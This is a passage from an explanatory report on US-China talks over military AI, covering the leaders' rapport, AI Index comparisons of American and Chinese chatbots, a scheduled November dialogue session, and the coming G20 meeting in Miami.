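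Chan thinks Trump feels free to approve the talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. If so, the talks depend on the superiority that the Palme Commission wanted both sides to give up, and they could become harder as China catches up. China may already be close. According to Huxiu, user ratings in Stanford's 2026 AI Index imply that the best American chatbot would beat the best Chinese one in only about 55% of direct comparisons. However, those ratings measure how much people like a model's answers, and are weak evidence of either country's capacity for cyberattacks or supply of chips.

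The agreements also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge. An unwritten understanding about military AI may not last after either of them leaves office.

In the September texts, the two governments promised another exchange on AI in November, and their leaders discussed the subject in Shenzhen. The governments had also scheduled a separate session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report from Taiwan. By 4 December, neither government appears to have announced whether that session had taken place or been called off.

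Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, Sky News Arabia (2026) reports. They would strengthen the channel more by defining "incident" and naming an office in each country than by issuing another statement of principle. But the trade truce is due to expire less than four weeks later, and George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the November summit, expects both sides to look for something easier than AI and chips, such as sales of American farm products.
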